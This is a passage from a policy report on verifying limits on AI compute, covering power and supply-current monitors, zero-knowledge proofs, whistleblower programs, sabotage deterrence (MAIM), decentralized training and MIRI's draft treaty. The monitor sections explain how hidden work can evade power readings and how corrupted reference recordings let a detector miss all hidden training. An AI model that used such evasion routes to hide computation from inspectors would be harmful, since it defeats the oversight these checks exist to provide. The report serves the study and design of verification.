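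This design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can serve a model as a self-contained unit, with modest traffic in and out. A training run may connect every chip in a data center, so the verifier would have to put the whole cluster inside one monitored perimeter or tap internal links that carry far more data. Perimeter taps are meant to stop an owner from getting the results of secret work out. They do not record the computation itself, and they depend on guards and sensors to make sure that the results cannot leave another way.

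### What power readings can show

A meter on the power cable is cheaper than a network tap, and its readings do not pass through anything the owner controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much a verifier could learn from such a meter. But the energy used per operation varies. On the A100, an older Nvidia data-center chip, the most energy-intensive operations they tested used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, so the same reading could reflect very different amounts of computation.

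β is the largest amount of hidden work that the power readings cannot rule out, divided by the work the machine could do if it spent all its time on the declared type of arithmetic. In the worst case β was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the chip performs some types of arithmetic faster than others. This bound is deliberately pessimistic, but a schedule constructed as a test did hide work equal to a β of 0.41. A power meter alone is therefore close to useless for enforcing a compute limit.

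Other information lowers β considerably. The worst case is when declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity, and β falls to zero when declared work fills it, since nothing else fits. Under the strictest conditions considered, in which the verifier can also re-execute the declared work, β fell to 0.059. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is still equivalent to 5,900 chips, slightly worse than the 5% error that was enough for a very large training run in the earlier example. The calculation also assumes that the declared work ran, which a power meter cannot confirm. The measurements come from single chips in a laboratory, read through the chip's own energy counter rather than an external meter.

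Looking for the pattern of a workload is more promising than adding up its energy. Earlier classifiers, trained on labeled examples, could recognize AI training with 97% or 98% accuracy, but detection fell as low as 43% for a kind of disguised training that was not in those examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor trained instead on recordings of one H200 while it was idle or running declared inference. The recordings came from a sensor on the chip's supply cable, and the monitor flagged anything that looked different from them. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

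The monitor depends entirely on its reference recordings. When these left out a type of declared work, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly whenever that work ran, so the verifier would at least know something was wrong. Corrupted recordings were worse, because the monitor could then miss hidden training without raising false alarms during declared work. With one badly assembled reference, it missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms. Kimpson recommends that inspectors watch the recordings being made and regularly run known training to test the monitor, though a monitor that passes may still miss other hidden work.

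The experiment used one chip and a model of 168 million parameters (individual weights), which is tiny by current standards. It did not test hidden training that had been adapted to the monitor, as a government would adapt its own. A commercial data center runs many models under changing loads, so inspectors would need a reference for every kind of work. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which may be innocent.

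### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography might remove the need to put secret records into a shared cluster. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without seeing the secret information that makes it true. An AI model's owner first publishes a hash of the weights, then proves that the model with those weights produced a certain output from a certain input. The verifier never sees the weights and does not have to repeat the computation.

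Proving inference takes a lot of computation, but no longer an absurd amount. The zkLLM system takes 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) through a 13-billion-parameter model. If the verifier asks for proofs of 3,000 random samples, enough for 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of the records are false, one A100 would need about 28 days and a hundred would need about seven hours. But leading models are much larger, and existing proof systems usually reveal the model's architecture, which developers treat as a trade secret.

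Training is much harder to prove, because the proof has to cover how the weights change at every step. VeriLoRA, another research system, needs about 250 seconds to prove one step of fine-tuning, a light form of additional training, on a 13-billion-parameter model. A full training run has far more steps and changes all the weights. Baker and colleagues estimated that proving a full run would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the run itself, so proving a one-month run would occupy the same chips for over 40,000 years. Most of these systems also use whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips round decimal numbers, so the proofs cover a slightly different calculation from the one the chip performed.

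Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think sampling could also solve the cost problem for training. In their design, the owner publishes hashes of intermediate results as training proceeds, and later proves only the steps and entries that an auditor picks at random. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and could be ready in about three years. Nobody has built it, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the part of training that computes how each weight should change. If that fails, the protocol would have to be redesigned. The first version would not cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centers, or models that use only some of their weights for each piece of text, as many leading models do.

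Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular computation follows from particular data. The owner could prove every declared run honestly and still use spare chips for an undeclared one. The owner could also have published hashes for a run that never took place, which is why Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include network taps in their design. The verifier would still have to know how many chips there are and account for their time.

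## Insiders, intelligence and activity that chip monitoring misses

Someone who works at a secret data center can report it even if no satellite image or chip register has revealed it, and large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed in the papers on three models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who build and guard data centers, supply the parts and pay the bills, some of whom would notice a secret project.

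### How a whistleblower program would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes detailed rules for whistleblowers. Employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers could report hidden chips, false declarations or banned training to the treaty's technical body or any member government, anonymously if they preferred. Members could not fire, prosecute or imprison them for it, and secrecy clauses in their contracts would have no force. Members would also offer asylum to them and their families. The IAEA's nuclear agreements contain no such protection for an informant whose own government retaliates.

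The usual model for rewards is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. In one case that Wasil and colleagues cite, Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle charges of misusing customers' money, and three whistleblowers received $83 million. A treaty body might have no fines to share, so member states would probably have to fund the rewards. Scher and colleagues leave rewards optional because a government may see them as paying its citizens to defect. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms the report, which would discourage false accusations.

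A government that is breaking the treaty can watch its engineers and tamper with their computers, so a secure website for reporting violations may not be enough. Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees regularly visit a nearby building that the verifier controls. They would all stay equally long, so a visit would not mark anyone as an informant. There, employees could privately read the parts of their employer's declarations that concern their own work and report any errors to the verifier. An engineer who doesn't know that a project is illegal may still know that it used twice as many chips as declared. The two sides would agree on the permitted questions in advance to stop the verifier from using the visits to collect trade secrets. The government could send impostors or leave people out, but the verifier could compare the group with published author lists and check that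 each person knows what the job requires.

The same visits allow for interviews, and contradictions in the answers can expose a violation even if nobody wants to report it. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

### The odds that someone talks

If n people know of a violation and each independently has a probability q of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With 500 people and q = 0.5%, that chance is about 92%, even though any one of them would almost certainly stay silent. If the state can carry out the violation with only 50 people knowing, the chance falls to 22%.

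But colleagues do not decide independently, because they hear the same threats and may share the belief that the project protects their country. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole workforce is too loyal or frightened to talk, and that otherwise each person has a 1% chance of reporting. The average chance per person is still 0.5%, but the chance of at least one report drops from 92% to about 50%, and adding more people could not raise it above 50%. A government planning a violation would also choose its staff for loyalty and tell each of them as little as possible.

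Baker and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how well whistleblower programs would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. They also expect these programs to strengthen the technical checks, because defeating a chip's security takes specialists, who could inform on the violation. One academic they interviewed thought that only a handful of groups in the United States do very good work on attacking hardware. But the number of potential informants will shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems that do this engineering to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could remove that behavior, but the people who removed it would then know about the violation.

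### What intelligence agencies can add

Intelligence agencies can look for the same evidence without the other state's permission. The IAEA has often learned of violations this way. Member states' intelligence helped it investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment and led it to demand a special inspection of North Korea's plutonium production. In MIRI's draft, the technical body would also do no spying of its own. The United States and China would each run a separate verification effort and receive everything the body learned. Smaller countries could partly rely on the two powers' interest in catching each other's violations.

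Intelligence is hard to share, though. A government that publishes its evidence may expose its source, and if it keeps the evidence secret, others have to take its word. An inspection could show whether the suspicion is correct, and the draft would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. However, the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would make other states suspicious, but they still would not know what was at the site.

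### Deterrence by sabotage

Intelligence could also support a strategy that needs no treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. They would fear that the rival could use it to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They might begin by covertly corrupting training runs and go on to open cyberattacks or the bombing of data centers. If each state expects sabotage, it has little reason to try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

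According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can sabotage it. A government would have to know where the rival's important computers are, how close its project is to becoming dangerous, and whether an attack has set the project back. The main red line Hendrycks proposes is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

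David Abecassis of MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor that line. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he points out that AI's contribution to research grows gradually, and that even developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. A foreign spy agency would know less. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that threatening sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, but Abecassis finds this circular, since a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can make a credible threat. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has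 tested the limit. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but a recursion could begin inside a laboratory without any outward sign.

Other critics question whether sabotage, or the threat of it, would work. Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Abecassis expects sabotage to cause delays, not failure, and notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm used against Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) add that a state loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or is attacked, so the threat may give it no reason to stop. Hendrycks and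 Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, and refusing all transparency would give other states a clearer idea of its intentions.

The most serious objection is that the standoff could start a war. Each side would be watching the other and preparing to attack on an ambiguous signal, which Mazarr and two RAND colleagues call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if defenses improve until covert sabotage no longer works, only the threat of open attack will remain. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They are right about the mutual suspicion, but a policy of planned sabotage gives governments another reason to act on it.

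Under MAIM, each state decides for itself, on secret evidence, what counts as a threat, so a state that has done nothing wrong has no agreed way to clear its name. Under a verified treaty, both sides know the rule and how to measure compliance, and an innocent state can use the evidence to defend itself. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification, and they expect deterrence to give states a reason to agree to it.

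RAND's alternatives rely on resilience. Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programs and make their own programs harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. But Mazarr's measures include hiding and dispersing AI infrastructure, which would defeat much of the purpose of a chip register.

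### Training across many sites

A state that splits its hidden chips among small sites has to train one model across all of them. This used to be impractical because chips exchange huge amounts of data during training. Newer methods let each site train separately for many steps and then send the others a compressed summary of the changes to its copy of the model.

The largest public run of this kind by March 2026 trained a model with 72 billion parameters on computers that separate participants contributed over the internet. The developers of Templar, a network for such training, reported in *Checkpoint One* that communication added only 6% overhead in one of their runs. That figure does not include any extra computation a scattered run might need to reach the same quality. Google researchers describe another method in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). According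 to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States with 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary distributed training, and the model matched one trained in a single data center on standard language tests.

Decentralized training runs over the internet are still small. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 439*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI finds that these runs are growing about twentyfold a year and could technically reach the frontier, but that their organizers are unlikely to gather enough computers this decade. That obstacle is less reassuring for a government that has already hidden chips, because it would not have to recruit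 volunteers.

Scattered training could also reach a low treaty limit much sooner than it could reach the frontier. Templar's effective capacity was about 9 × 10^17 FLOP a second, or about 2,250 H100s at the rate used earlier. At that speed, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in 13 days. Tracking chips from the factory would still work against scattered training, as Baker and colleagues observe, and so would whistleblower programs, since every additional site needs staff.

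### Better algorithms

A fixed compute limit allows more capable models every year because developers find ways to train with less. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP four years later, and about 120 chips could produce it in the time that 10,000 had needed. Progress is also uneven, and the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own, equal to nearly two years of average progress.

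The rate may not stay at threefold. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to do much of AI development could find more efficient algorithms sooner, which would offset limits on hardware. If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, for example, the same 10^26 FLOP would shrink to 10^22 in four years.

### Gains after pretraining

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. A cap on pretraining alone would not count the computation used after it. Reinforcement learning can make a pretrained model much better at mathematics or programming. A developer can also improve a model's answers without changing its weights by letting it work longer on each problem, which uses more computation during inference. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's o-series models, which work this way, may be an early sign that limits on training are becoming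 less effective.

Reinforcement learning also worsens the problem of scattered sites. For much of the work, the model attempts tasks, and each attempt can run separately. Epoch AI notes in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* that this work is easier to divide among sites than pretraining.

Counting all training compute, including reinforcement learning, would close part of the gap. Inference is more difficult because a treaty that keeps existing AI services running has to permit large amounts of it. The verifier would need to know whether the chips were serving customers or running forbidden research, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to check than whether someone is training a new model. They thought it less urgent in August 2025 because models did not seem capable of advancing AI research very much, but models are now used for more of that research.

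### MIRI's answer

MIRI's draft treaty would set very low limits on training and restrict research as well, to close these gaps. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a tenth of the compute used to train the largest models of 2024. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Additional training of existing models would be limited separately to 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the main limit. The weights of many of them are public, so the treaty could not stop people from using those models.

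Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it to a declared and monitored site within 120 days. They would have to switch the chips off if inspectors could not tell what they were doing. Sixteen H100s can perform about 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year at the rate used earlier, a fifth of the main limit. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, in about 18 months that amount would achieve what 10^24 FLOP does now, and in less than six years it would achieve what 10^26 FLOP does now. Low limits therefore help for only a few years unless algorithmic progress slows.

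For this reason the draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on decentralized training and better AI chips. An international office would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

A new algorithm may exist only as a few pages of notes, so the checks focus on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked in restricted fields, track where they worked next, and place auditors in high-risk organizations. An unfamiliar method in a permitted training run would also suggest that someone had done forbidden research. Governments could offer the researchers other work,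 as an international center did for Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort but admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape attention. Watching researchers would also reveal less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

Scher and colleagues concede that under the restrictions the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and investors would lose money, possibly for decades. Governments could misuse the power to monitor researchers, and American courts might strike down a ban on publishing ideas. The closest precedent for such a ban is the American rule that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates free speech, because the government dropped the 1979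 case that could have settled it. Scher and colleagues reply that uncontrolled development could leave fewer than a dozen people in control of superintelligence, which they consider a greater threat to freedom.

NIPP, a US think tank on defense policy, rejects the underlying approach. It argues that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap, and that China would gain from slowing others down while it catches up. The first objection is stronger against the research limits than against the chip limits, because chips can at least be counted. A government could accept a register of its data centers but still refuse to let a rival's officials question its scientists.
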